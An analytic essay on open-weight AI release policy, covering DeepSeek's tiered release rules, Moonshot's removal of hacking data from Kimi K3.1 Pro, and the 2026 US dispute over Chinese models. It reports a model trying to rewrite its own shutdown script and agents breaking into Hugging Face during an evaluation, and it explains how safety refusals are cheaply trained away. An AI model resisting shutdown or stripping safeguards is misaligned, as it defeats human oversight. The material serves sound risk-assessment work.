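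Casper, who also worked on that review, wrote with colleagues in March 2026 that gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported retraining it before release the way an attacker might. Inkling came out after both studies. Anyone deciding whether to use or host the other models had little evidence beyond the developer's own claims. A missing test does not show that a model is dangerous, and some developers may have run tests they did not publish.

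Asking every developer to copy OpenAI's worst-case testing would be a mistake. In *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026) use the EU legal principle of proportionality to decide how much testing is justified. According to the European Commission, the principle has three steps. A test is suitable if it provides enough information about a specific risk. It is necessary if no less burdensome test would provide comparable information. The last step, balancing, weighs what the test would reveal against the burden on the developer.

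Training a translation model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, as a university might, takes about 6 × 10^20 FLOP. At the processor speed estimated for DeepSeek-V3, that is about 490 processor-hours, or roughly $1,500 at $3 an hour. A million-dollar worst-case study would cost more than 600 times as much as training the model, and would probably find nothing.

A proportional test might take the university a few days. The university would train away any refusals, which takes little compute for a model this small, then run a set of multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology and some easy hacking challenges. OpenAI has stopped reporting results on high-school-level challenges because they are too easy for its models, but they suit a small model. If the model fails them, professional challenges will add nothing useful. The university would compare the scores with those of a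 public model of similar size, publish them with a short account of the training data, and release the weights if nothing stood out.

Size alone should not decide how much testing a model needs. The adapters that imitate real people are tiny, but their purpose makes them dangerous. A small model trained on virology data should be tested more closely on virology than a larger model trained to write poetry. For a derivative, the developer could rely on the original model's tests and check only what the new training might have changed. A compressed version of a well-tested model would then need very little new testing, while a version trained on hacking exercises would need a new test of its hacking ability.

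The boundary for light testing will also have to move. OpenAI warns in its study that even small open models may reach its High level if progress continues at a similar pace.

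## DeepSeek's three tiers for releasing weights

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy setting out when it will withhold the weights of its models. The company has released most of its weights under the permissive MIT licence and intends to keep publishing them. Under the policy, it compares each candidate for release with models that are already available, so a rival's release can change which checks the candidate needs.

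The 12-page document may not be final. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网, reports that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December, although users had saved copies. DeepSeek does not appear to have explained the removal. It may be revising the policy or may have published the document too early.

### Four risk areas and two approvals

DeepSeek assesses models for four dangers. Cyberattack covers large-scale attacks on computer systems. Chemical and biological risk covers anything that makes such weapons easier to design, obtain or use. Harmful manipulation means persuading or deceiving large numbers of people or key decision-makers. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) lists self-replication, self-improvement, deception and power-seeking among the behaviours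 DeepSeek includes under this heading.

A model gets a separate grade in each of four areas, and its overall ranking does not count. This helps harmless releases, because the world's best translation model could still get the lowest grade in all four. It also identifies models that are mediocre overall but unusually good at biology. One high grade triggers the stricter conditions for the whole model, because DeepSeek can't publish the harmless parts separately.

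Before a release, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available protections reduce the risk to an acceptable level. For example, the company distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). This distinction is less useful for published weights than for a hosted model, because a user can retrain a published model to do things it was not inclined to do before.

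DeepSeek approves hosted service and open weights separately, so a model approved for use on the company's servers may still not be approved for download. It tests every candidate for open release with its service-level filters turned off, because those filters do not come with the weights.

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, to assess its model V4-Pro-0813, and Concordia published the results on 25 November. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and in 12% with them. Testing only the hosted service would have missed most of that behaviour.

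Turning off the filters does not remove the refusals that DeepSeek trained into the model. OpenAI removed those as well when it tested gpt-oss, but DeepSeek does not seem to have promised to do the same. If DeepSeek tests only the unaltered model, it could give a low risk grade to a model that becomes much more dangerous after a few hours of retraining.

### The conditions in each tier

The grades, L1, L2 and L3, depend on how a model compares with the strongest model that anyone can download and with the hosted frontier, meaning the best models that companies offer only through their own servers. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) sets out the conditions most fully.

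| Tier | Level in a risk area | Conditions for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the ordinary safety assessment, including tests without service-level filters |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the hosted frontier | Red-line analysis, strict protective measures, tests without filters, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
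| L3 | At or above the hosted frontier | Red-line analysis that shows a recorded safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable. The company takes its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has five categories across the four areas. The analysis covers where people will use the model, who might misuse it, and what its abilities would let them do. For example, the ability to write exploits might be acceptable in a service open only to vetted security testers, but unacceptable if criminals could use it to attack hospitals. DeepSeek does not control who uses published weights or where, so it should assume malicious users and harmful settings.

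At L2, DeepSeek must give priority to protections that still work after release. Removing dangerous material from the training data would qualify, unlike a filter on its servers. DeepSeek must also consider releasing the model in stages, but it is not required to release it that way.

At L3 the default is to withhold the weights. DeepSeek can publish them only if the red-line analysis finds a safety margin between the model's remaining risk and the red line, and the company keeps an internal record of that margin. DeepSeek could still offer a withheld model as a hosted service if it judged the risk of doing so acceptable. People who need to run models on their own premises would then have to use an older or weaker one. A thief could also publish withheld weights, and the policy includes measures against theft.

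If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable at any tier, it will not go ahead with the release. It can then pause the release, switch to another version of the model, or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

Under DeepSeek's tiers, GLM-5.3 would have been L2 for cyberattack, because CAISI's assessment put it ahead of other open models in cybersecurity but behind the best American ones. DeepSeek would need a red-line analysis and committee approval to publish a model with that grade. But the grade depends on which hosted model is treated as the frontier. GLM-5.3 would have been on the edge of L3 if compared with Claude Mythos Preview, which it nearly matched in Anthropic's exploit tests, but the newer Mythos 5 was well ahead of GLM-5.3.

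DeepSeek probably couldn't have tested Mythos Preview, which was not open to the public, and would have had to rely on published scores. Even when DeepSeek can test a rival's hosted model, it can't turn off the rival's filters. If those filters block some of the tasks, the rival's model will score below its real ability. DeepSeek's candidate will then look closer to the frontier than it is, which at least makes DeepSeek more cautious.

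### How a rival's release changes a grade

Suppose DeepSeek rates models' hacking ability from 0 to 100. The strongest open model scores 60 and the strongest hosted model scores 80. DeepSeek has three candidates for release, which score 55, 65 and 82. Then a rival publishes the weights of a model that scores 70.

| Candidate's score | Tier before the rival's release (open 60, hosted 80) | Tier after it (open 70, hosted 80) |
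|---|---|---|
| 55 | L1 | L1 |
| 65 | L2 | L1 |
| 82 | L3 | L3 |

The candidate at 65 has dropped from L2 to L1, although its weights and what an attacker could do with them have not changed. DeepSeek can now publish it without a red-line analysis or the committee's approval.

The upper boundary moves too. If another company launched a hosted model that scored 90, the candidate at 82 would drop from L3 to L2. DeepSeek would still have to analyse the red lines, but it would no longer need a recorded margin to publish. This is harder to defend than the first change, because the hosted model has filters and monitoring that a published copy of the candidate would lack.

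DeepSeek's decisions will be less mechanical than this example. According to ChinaTechNews, the company relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits. Test scores also have margins of error, so a candidate that scores 58, plus or minus 3 points, may not be weaker than an open model that scores 60. It would be sensible to put such a model in the higher tier, since a mistake there would only lead to some extra analysis.

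### What relative thresholds get right

Under a relative threshold, a developer doesn't have to withhold a model when doing so would protect hardly anyone. Suppose 100 people would misuse the candidate at 65 if it were the best open model. Once the rival's model at 70 is public, perhaps 95 of them would use that instead. If DeepSeek withheld its own model, it would hinder only the other five, and every honest user who preferred that model would have to do without it.

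Those five people could still matter. They might prefer DeepSeek's model because it runs on cheaper hardware or works better in their language. A model that scores 55 and runs on a laptop may help more criminals than one that scores 60 and needs eight expensive processors, yet DeepSeek's comparison would put the laptop model in L1. DeepSeek could fix this fairly easily by comparing each candidate with open models that run on similar hardware.

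DeepSeek's lower boundary is well placed. A model graded L1 in some area by definition scores below the best open model there, so any DeepSeek release that raises the top open score must go through the red-line analysis. A rule that applied only to models at the hosted frontier would miss nearly all of these releases, since open models usually trail hosted ones.

### How small steps add up

The policy partly addresses the objection that small increases in risk add up. For each hazard, DeepSeek records its severity and likelihood, how uncertain the estimate is and why, and the release's marginal and cumulative contributions. The policy does not define these two contributions, but the difference is easy to see in a series of releases.

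Suppose again that the strongest open model scores 60, and that DeepSeek and its rivals then publish five models in turn. The scores measure risk only roughly, and risk may well rise faster than the scores.

| Release | Score | Strongest open model before it | Marginal rise | Total rise since 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's first | 64 | 60 | 4 | 4 |
| A rival's first | 68 | 64 | 4 | 8 |
| DeepSeek's second | 72 | 68 | 4 | 12 |
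| A rival's second | 76 | 72 | 4 | 16 |
| DeepSeek's third | 75 | 76 | 0 | 16 |

The last column shows that open models have gained 16 points in total, while the marginal column shows only four small gains and then none. DeepSeek's first two releases account for 8 of those points, so its cumulative entry would be half as large if it counted only its own models. It should count everyone's, because an attacker can use any of them. It should also measure from a fixed date, because if the starting point moved to each new release, the cumulative entry would just repeat the marginal one.

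Now suppose the red line is at 78 and DeepSeek wants a margin of 5 points, so it won't publish anything above 73. Its first two releases pass. Its third model is at 75, but by the time DeepSeek finishes it, the rival has already published a model at 76. The third model is therefore L1, and DeepSeek can release it without the analysis that would have led it to withhold the model a month earlier.

The cumulative entry would make this visible, and DeepSeek could still refuse to publish if it judged the remaining risk unacceptable. Refusing would achieve little here, though, because the stronger model is already out. The entry is more useful earlier in the series, when DeepSeek's own release would raise the open frontier. At the second release, for example, the committee could see that open models had already gained 8 points and were about to gain 4 more. It might then stage the release or wait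 until defenders had caught up. But DeepSeek would need to say what level of cumulative contribution changes a decision, because recording the number would not by itself stop a release.

The policy also can't stop a rival from publishing a stronger model, and DeepSeek might even gain by waiting for that to happen. An L2 candidate needs analysis and approval today, but the company could hold it for a few weeks until the stronger model is out, and then release it as L1.

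DeepSeek could weaken this incentive by counting a rival's model as a reference only after people had been able to download it for, say, three months. The candidate at 65 would stay in L2 during that time, but DeepSeek could still release it after a red-line analysis and committee approval, so the drawback is modest. The delay would give outsiders time to find out how dangerous the rival's model is before it becomes a reference for others.

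### How far open models trail closed ones

L2 covers the gap between the best open model and the best hosted one, so its width depends on how far open models lag. On cyber tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, and CAISI estimated about four months for GLM-5.3 in September. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate of the average lag in general ability is also four months.

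*Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), judged that Chinese models, especially open-weight ones, seemed to have caught up with or passed their global counterparts. This broad judgment compares Chinese models with those from the rest of the world and doesn't measure the lag between open and closed models.

To turn months into points on a test, multiply the lag by the speed at which the frontier improves. If the best hosted models gain 4 points a month, a lag of four months makes L2 16 points wide, and a lag of seven months makes it 28:

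4 months × 4 points = 16 points

7 months × 4 points = 28 points

A narrow L2 makes the policy stricter for a company that improves quickly. Suppose DeepSeek's last model scored 60, matching the best open model, and its next one scores 78. The new model is L2 if the hosted frontier is at 88, but L3 if the frontier is at 76, in which case DeepSeek can't publish it without a recorded margin. If open models caught up with the hosted frontier, L2 would disappear, and any model that advanced the open frontier would need that margin.

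The width of L2 also changes when closed developers speed up or slow down. 刘 reports that Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model from November to January for safety reasons. If all closed developers paused for two months while open models kept gaining 4 points a month, a 20-point gap would shrink to 12. More of DeepSeek's candidates would then reach L3, so caution at American companies would make a Chinese company's release rules stricter. It would be more troubling if closed developers raced ahead, because L2 would widen and DeepSeek could release more powerful models without having to show a margin.

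Based on this lag, withholding an L3 model would delay the open release of a frontier hacking ability by roughly four to seven months, if other developers publish as soon as they catch up. Defenders would have that long to prepare.

These estimates cover only hacking and general ability. The lag could be quite different for biology, where a developer can filter the training data. Manipulation and loss of control are harder to score than hacking. A tester can count working exploits, but can't run an experiment in which a model tries to mislead a whole country. DeepSeek will need to rely much more on judgment to decide whether a model is L2 or L3 in these two areas.

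### How large a margin is large enough

For the strongest models, release depends on the safety margin, but the policy doesn't say how to measure it. 程 names this as one of the unsolved problems. Suppose the red line is at 90 and an L3 candidate scores 82, an apparent margin of 8 points. The test may be wrong by 3 points, and better software for running the model could add another 6 after release. Together these would take the score to 91, past the line.

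Instead of a score, the company could estimate how much money and skill an attacker would need to cross the red line with the model. That may be a better unit because it would be more informative for someone deciding whether to release the model. But it would also be harder to estimate, and easier to adjust to get the desired answer.

Nobody outside the company has to check the result. The ethics committee has at least seven members, from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and can choose to invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek keeps the people who evaluate a model separate from those who manage its release, which is a useful protection. Still, the committee that decides includes people whose work depends on releasing products. 刘 doubts that companies will keep self-imposed safety commitments when these conflict with commercial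 interests.

DeepSeek promises to publish a model card with every general-purpose model. The card must confirm that the company assessed the model under its policy, summarise the test results (including any from outside evaluators) and give the reasons for release. This is more than most developers of open models provide. But according to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek has not committed to publishing the full margin analysis, so readers might learn that an L3 model had a sufficient margin without learning how large it was.

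The company could let an outside organisation read the full analysis and publish a short opinion on it. It has already paid Concordia AI to test one model. Concordia helped write the red lines, so it knows how to apply them, though it might be reluctant to conclude that they were badly drawn. A second evaluator that had no part in writing the framework would help.

### If released weights prove dangerous

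After publishing a model, DeepSeek will follow news and research about it and accept reports from users. If the model's safety results are worse than expected, DeepSeek will look for the cause and change its training data, training methods or detection tools. These changes could improve the next version and protect users of the hosted service, but they don't affect copies people have already downloaded.

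The policy would be stronger if it committed DeepSeek to specific steps in that situation. The company could promise to warn the makers of affected software before making the problem public, and to help repositories find and remove the files. It could also commit to retesting published models, since otherwise it may learn of a problem only from the news.

A mistake would also affect later grades. Suppose DeepSeek publishes a model that scores 65, and a year later somebody gets it to 75 with better software. If no other open model scores higher, 75 becomes the reference. A new candidate that scores 72 with the same software would then be L1, because a stronger model is already public. This would be true even if DeepSeek would never have published the first model had it known the model could reach 75. DeepSeek could prevent this by requiring a red-line analysis whenever a candidate comes close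 to a red line, whatever its tier.

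## Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of hacking material from training

A developer whose model exceeds a release threshold can try to weaken the dangerous ability and then release the model, instead of withholding it. Moonshot AI tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It made the model available in its apps and hosted service on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. The weights are on Hugging Face, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

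Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, a late stage of training in which a model practises tasks and the developer's software rewards success. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

The model also became better at hacking as Moonshot increased the post-training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this to security material in the general data used just before post-training, and to security tasks among the practice exercises. For the open release, Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming tasks. Maier writes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose. This claim is hard to reconcile with the security exercises.

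### What a drop of 9.5 points leaves

Moonshot measured the effect with an internal benchmark for developing exploits. The benchmark uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the software's defences switched on. The model receives the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and gets three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports four scores.

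| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if the test has 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |

The last column is an inference from the percentages. The smallest test that could produce all four scores has 21 tasks. On a test of that size, the removal would have lowered K3.1 Pro's score by two tasks, which could easily be chance. A larger test would make the result firmer, but small tests are common in this field. CAISI gave its estimate of K3's hacking ability an unusually wide margin of error because it relied on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

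If the scores are accurate, most of the new hacking ability remained despite the removal. The extra training added 48 points to K3's score, and would have added 57 without the removal.

An attacker could also make up the difference by trying more often. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the released model's 81% success rate within three attempts would mean about 43% per attempt, and the unfiltered model's 90.5% would mean about 54%. At least one of five attempts with the released model would then succeed about 94% of the time, compared with 90.5% for three attempts with the unfiltered model. As with GLM-5.3, repeated attempts probably help less than this in practice.

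Moonshot wanted only to avoid extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with an open release, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Maier reports that the company says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This relative threshold allows an open model to be better at hacking than every other open model, as long as older closed models are better still. Outsiders can't check the comparison because it depends on Moonshot's own test. If the unfiltered version was also behind those closed models, the rule would have allowed Moonshot to publish it too.

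The removal looks more useful when Kimi K3.1 Pro is compared with other open models. By Moonshot's figures, the unfiltered version would have beaten DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which people could already download, but the released version did not. Under DeepSeek's tiers, that could be the difference between L2 and L1 for cyberattack. But if the test has 21 tasks, each version's score is only one task away from that of DeepSeek's model.

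### Why filtering can outlast refusals

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights, so anyone who removes the refusals, as people did with GLM-5.3, can get at it.

Filtering happens earlier, when the developer prepares the training data. Suppose 300 scientific papers contain the steps for making a certain pathogen more dangerous. If the developer removes those papers before training, the model never learns the steps. Someone who later trains away the model's refusals gets a model that will respond but still can't give the right answer, and may give a wrong one. To get the right answer, that person has to find the missing information and supply it.

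O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove material that could help with biological threats. The filter first flagged documents containing suspicious terms, and a trained classifier then selected which of those to remove. Filtering added less than 1% to the training computation.

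The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats and showed no loss in unrelated abilities. The researchers then trained the filtered models on text about biological threats, as an attacker might. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best earlier methods, which are applied after the original training.

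In computing terms, this is still a cheap attack:

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP

At the processor speed estimated for DeepSeek-V3, that takes about ten hours on one processor and costs about $30. Getting the text is harder, since 300 million tokens would fill about 2,000 thick books. Filtering therefore hinders a well-read specialist much less than someone who doesn't know where to find the dangerous material. It is also uncertain how well the result carries over to the largest models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the model tested, and a larger model may learn a missing subject from fewer examples.

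The protection also failed when the researchers put the relevant information in the prompt, as a search tool might. They therefore recommend combining filtering with other safeguards. A developer can monitor the search tool on a model it hosts, but anyone with the weights can attach their own search tool.

### Why hacking is harder to remove than biology

Someone attacking a program usually has the most important information, because it is in the program. In Moonshot's test, the model starts with the source code and a hint about the flaw. In *Deep Ignorance*, supplying the missing information at the time of use defeated the filter, and in hacking the model is normally given information this way.

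Biology depends more than hacking does on facts discovered by experiment, such as how a particular change to a virus affects it. A model can't work out many of these facts by reasoning, however intelligent it is. Checking a guess also requires a laboratory and perhaps weeks of work, whereas a hacking agent can run its exploit, read the error message and try again within seconds.

Programming and hacking also require many of the same skills. A programmer who fixes a memory error has to understand why the program wrote data in the wrong place, and an attacker needs the same understanding to exploit it. Ordinary collections of code contain huge numbers of such fixes. Keeping them leaves in a good deal of security training, but filtering them all out would probably make the model worse at programming.

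Tests of the earlier K3 fit this explanation. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model kept track of an attack, interpreted its tools' output correctly and recovered from failed approaches more consistently than GLM-5.2. An agent needs those skills for any long programming task, so a developer can't remove them by deleting documents about hacking.

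K3 is also evidence on the other side, because it was a strong general model but poor at writing exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. An American official had accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. If Moonshot did this, the answers probably included little hacking, since Anthropic restricts the use of Fable for hacking. A model's general ability and hacking ability can therefore differ to some extent, and the choice of training data may affect by how much.

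However, K3.1 Pro's score rose from 33% to 81% even though Moonshot had removed the security material it identified. The general programming exercises may have taught the model to hack, or the filter may have missed a lot of relevant data. Moonshot's comparison of two versions can't show which explanation is right. If a third version, trained with a much stricter filter, still scored close to 80%, leftover security data would be an unlikely cause.

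Moonshot also filtered later in the process than O'Brien and colleagues did. K3.1 Pro began as a finished K3, so it presumably still has whatever K3 learned about security in its original training. Moonshot mainly withheld further training text and practice. An attacker could supply the practice by retraining the model on the many published flaws, because a computer can check automatically whether an exploit works. The model's size would make this expensive. OpenAI published a test of gpt-oss after such retraining, but Moonshot does not appear to have done so for K3.1 Pro, so the durability that O'Brien and colleagues found in biology can't be assumed here.

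### A test on simulated networks

On 8 December the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own results for K3.1 Pro. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes K3.1 Pro as the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, a closed model released in June, on the institute's new simulated networks.

*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed a 23-step attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. Every machine on the network had antivirus software. In a harder version that began outside the network, K3.1 Pro succeeded once in ten attempts, for about $42 in usage fees, and Mythos 5 never finished. Neither model broke into the third network, which had no known weakness.

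These networks had no defenders watching them, and AISI had planted a route for the attacker in the two that K3.1 Pro broke into. The institute did not test exploit development, the ability Moonshot had measured. It also had no unfiltered version for comparison, so the filtering may have reduced K3.1 Pro's success by a lot or hardly at all. Still, with hacking material removed from its training, K3.1 Pro performed about as well as one of the strongest closed models of four and a half months earlier, which is a poor result for filtering as a way to keep hacking ability below a threshold.

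K3.1 Pro also refused none of the tasks. AISI used the version on Moonshot's own service and didn't have to trick or modify it. Refusals would at least have been an obstacle for a beginner with an ordinary account. Filtering doesn't replace refusals, and Moonshot could have used both.

### What defenders lose

Moonshot argues that open models help defenders, especially organisations with old software that security experts rarely examine. This is a good argument for publishing K3.1 Pro, but it also counts against the filtering, because security teams often write exploits to find out whether a flaw is serious enough to fix at once.

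The same drop in success can hurt defenders more than attackers. Suppose a hospital wants to know which of 100 known flaws in its systems are exploitable, and all of them are. At Moonshot's rates, the unfiltered model would confirm about 90 and the released one 81, so the hospital would wrongly give nine more flaws a lower priority. An attacker needs only one working exploit. With three of those flaws to try, and an independent chance of success on each, the attacker would find one 99.9% of the time with the unfiltered model and 99.3% with the released one.

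Moonshot could reduce this drawback by offering the unfiltered version to vetted security teams on its own servers. Teams that must keep everything on-site would still have to use the released version or train it further themselves. Many hospitals could not afford to further train a model this large, but a well-funded criminal group might.

### Filtering as a condition of release

A government or repository could require developers to filter certain material out of training data before they publish weights. China's proposed export controls might already encourage such filtering. AsiaOne reports that the draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws. It is unclear whether these rules would cover a general model that is good at hacking, but a developer that had removed the relevant training data could more easily argue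 that they did not cover its model.

A rule that only required developers to filter their data would be easy to satisfy, and hard to check because most developers keep their training data private. K3.1 Pro would pass such a rule despite its score of 81%. A better rule would limit the dangerous ability that remains, measured after testers have retrained the model and given it the information an attacker could find. Developers should also publish the scores with and without filtering, as Moonshot did. That comparison is the best part of the release, because without it nobody outside the company would know how little the filtering had achieved.

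The timing of a filtering rule also matters, because a developer has to filter the data before training but can only test how dangerous the model is afterward. If the finished model fails, the developer must repeat at least part of the training. Moonshot needed to repeat only the later stages, but removing biological knowledge as thoroughly as O'Brien and colleagues did would mean restarting training from scratch. A developer planning a large open model should therefore filter dangerous biology from the beginning, when doing so adds almost nothing to the cost of training.

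Someone who adapts an existing model can't filter its original training data, because the original developer chose it. A filtering rule should therefore apply to whoever trains the base model. People who adapt the model would then need to show only that they had not put the dangerous material back. For example, a university fine-tuning a model to translate Frisian would have almost nothing to prove.

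## The 2026 dispute over banning Chinese open-weight models

In July 2026, news outlets reported that American officials were considering measures to keep US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia and 24 other companies and organisations responded with a public letter defending open weights, which OpenAI and Google signed a few days later. Anthropic, which did not sign, opposed a ban but asked for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The government backed away from the harshest options, at least for a time.

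### From Kimi K3 to the industry letter

The dispute began on 16 July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, which it later developed into K3.1 Pro. Kimi K3 performed nearly as well as the best American models at a much lower price. Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the administration had tried to restrict Chinese open models in 2025. Officials who favoured light regulation had stopped each attempt, but some had since left. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises New York Times reporting, describes a new debate among the White House chief of staff and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries.

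The options in the two reports would have affected American users very differently.

| Option | What it would restrict | Effect on a US company that already has the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List, a trade blacklist | What Americans may supply to a listed developer without a licence | No direct ban on running them |
| Sanctions | Dealings with the developer | Depends on the terms |
| Security advisory | Nothing, but it would warn companies off | None in law |
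| Order on hosting | Hosting a Chinese model without guaranteeing its security and accepting liability for a breach | Legal risk for any company that hosts the model |
| Supply-chain rules | Chinese models in American supply chains | Could forbid using them |
| Ban on cloud deals | Business between US cloud companies and Chinese developers | Private use could continue |
| Procurement rules | Which models federal agencies use | Little, unless the company sells to the government |

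Axios writes that an Entity List designation would "effectively cut off U.S. access without a license". That seems overstated for model weights, because the list controls exports to the named company, and downloading the company's published files doesn't export anything to it. Many companies would probably stop using the models anyway to avoid legal trouble. One of Axios' sources expected this kind of indirect pressure instead of an outright ban.

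In public, the administration defended open models and attacked Moonshot's methods. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy Anthropic's Fable model. He called ordinary distillation vital to open innovation but large-scale covert distillation unacceptable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" in such cases.

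The accusation that Moonshot copied Fable 5 remains unproved, and Masnick (2026), who edits the technology blog Techdirt, doubts that Moonshot had time to do it. Anthropic launched the model on 9 June, and the June export order took it offline from the 12th until 1 July. Moonshot would have had less than three weeks of access before K3 appeared. That is too short to train a large model from scratch, but it might be enough to collect Fable 5's answers for a late stage of training.

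The security case against K3 in particular was also weak. On 23 July, the British and American government testing institutes reported that its hacking ability was well below that of other leading models, so a rule based on dangerous ability would have provided little reason to single it out.

The companies published their letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026), the next day. The first signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and the security company CrowdStrike. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX signed over the weekend, according to *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026).

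OpenAI's signature was surprising because the New York Times had found, according to The Decoder, that both OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security. OpenAI told the Times that open and closed models both have a role, and that China's progress was a reason for a national framework. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors.

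The letter's signatories had commercial interests too. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and cloud companies rent them servers. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the New York Times that the dispute was mostly about money and market power. Both sides stood to gain, so their motives are a poor guide to who was right.

### What users would lose

Some research is impossible without a model's weights. Andrew Arditi's team examined and altered open models directly to find that a small part of a model controls its refusals. Other people then used the finding to strip refusals from models, so open weights helped both safety researchers and attackers. Arditi's team worked with models of at most 72 billion parameters, far smaller than K3, so protecting lower-risk releases would preserve much research of this kind, though some questions can be studied only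 in the strongest models.

The evidence on competition is mainly about price. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* puts GLM-5.2 within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the cost. The price is low partly because any company with servers can offer an open-weight model, so competition between hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. The provider of a closed model faces no competition from other hosts of the same model.

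Customers have responded, and in July the five most-used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The ranking measures how much text each model processes, so it favours cheap models that people use heavily. It doesn't show that closed developers were losing revenue at the same rate.

The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* argues that open models offer privacy and local control. A company that runs one can keep its data on its own machines, choose when to change versions, and disconnect the model from the internet. A common worry about Chinese AI is that it will send users' data to China. A downloaded model on an isolated server can't do that, though a Chinese app may, so a government concerned about data could restrict the apps and still allow the downloads.

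Local control does not protect a company against flaws inside the model. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites independent tests in which Chinese models were far easier than American ones to jailbreak, or to hijack with instructions that an attacker had placed in text the model reads, such as an email. Several models also wrote less secure code for some users than for others. These flaws are the best argument for limiting American companies' use of the models, because the companies themselves would be the victims. They support testing each model and reviewing the code it writes, but they are a poor argument for a ban by nationality, because it would exclude sound Chinese models and admit insecure ones from elsewhere.

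A company with its own copy also doesn't depend on the provider. Fable 5's customers lost access for nineteen days because of the June order, while people running GLM-5.2 could keep using it. Constantin points out that Anthropic had objected to that order with an argument much like the letter's. American open models would give users the same independence, but Axios reported in July that powerful American alternatives were scarce. A ban would therefore have most hurt companies that needed a strong model they could run themselves.

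### GLM-5.2 and the break-in at Hugging Face

A break-in at Hugging Face in July illustrated the signatories' argument about defence. Autonomous AI agents reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The agents were OpenAI's and were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, as METR described in August.

After Hugging Face cut off the attacker, it tried to use leading commercial models to help analyse its logs and work out what had happened, according to SiliconANGLE. This meant sending the models large amounts of real attack data, including the attacker's commands and exploit code. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender studying an exploit from an attacker building one.

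The company switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run within its own infrastructure, so it did not have to send the stolen credentials and attack data to another provider. A company without technical staff could not easily have done the same. GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters alone would require the memory of ten 80-gigabyte processors.

SiliconANGLE ranks GLM-5.2 alongside Fable 5, but GLM-5.2 never took full control of a program in one of Anthropic's later exploit tests. It could still help Hugging Face, because understanding an attack from its traces is easier than inventing one. A release threshold based on the ability to build exploits could therefore have left GLM-5.2 available. The episode is good evidence for protecting releases below such a threshold, but little evidence about whether defenders need open access to the most capable hacking models.

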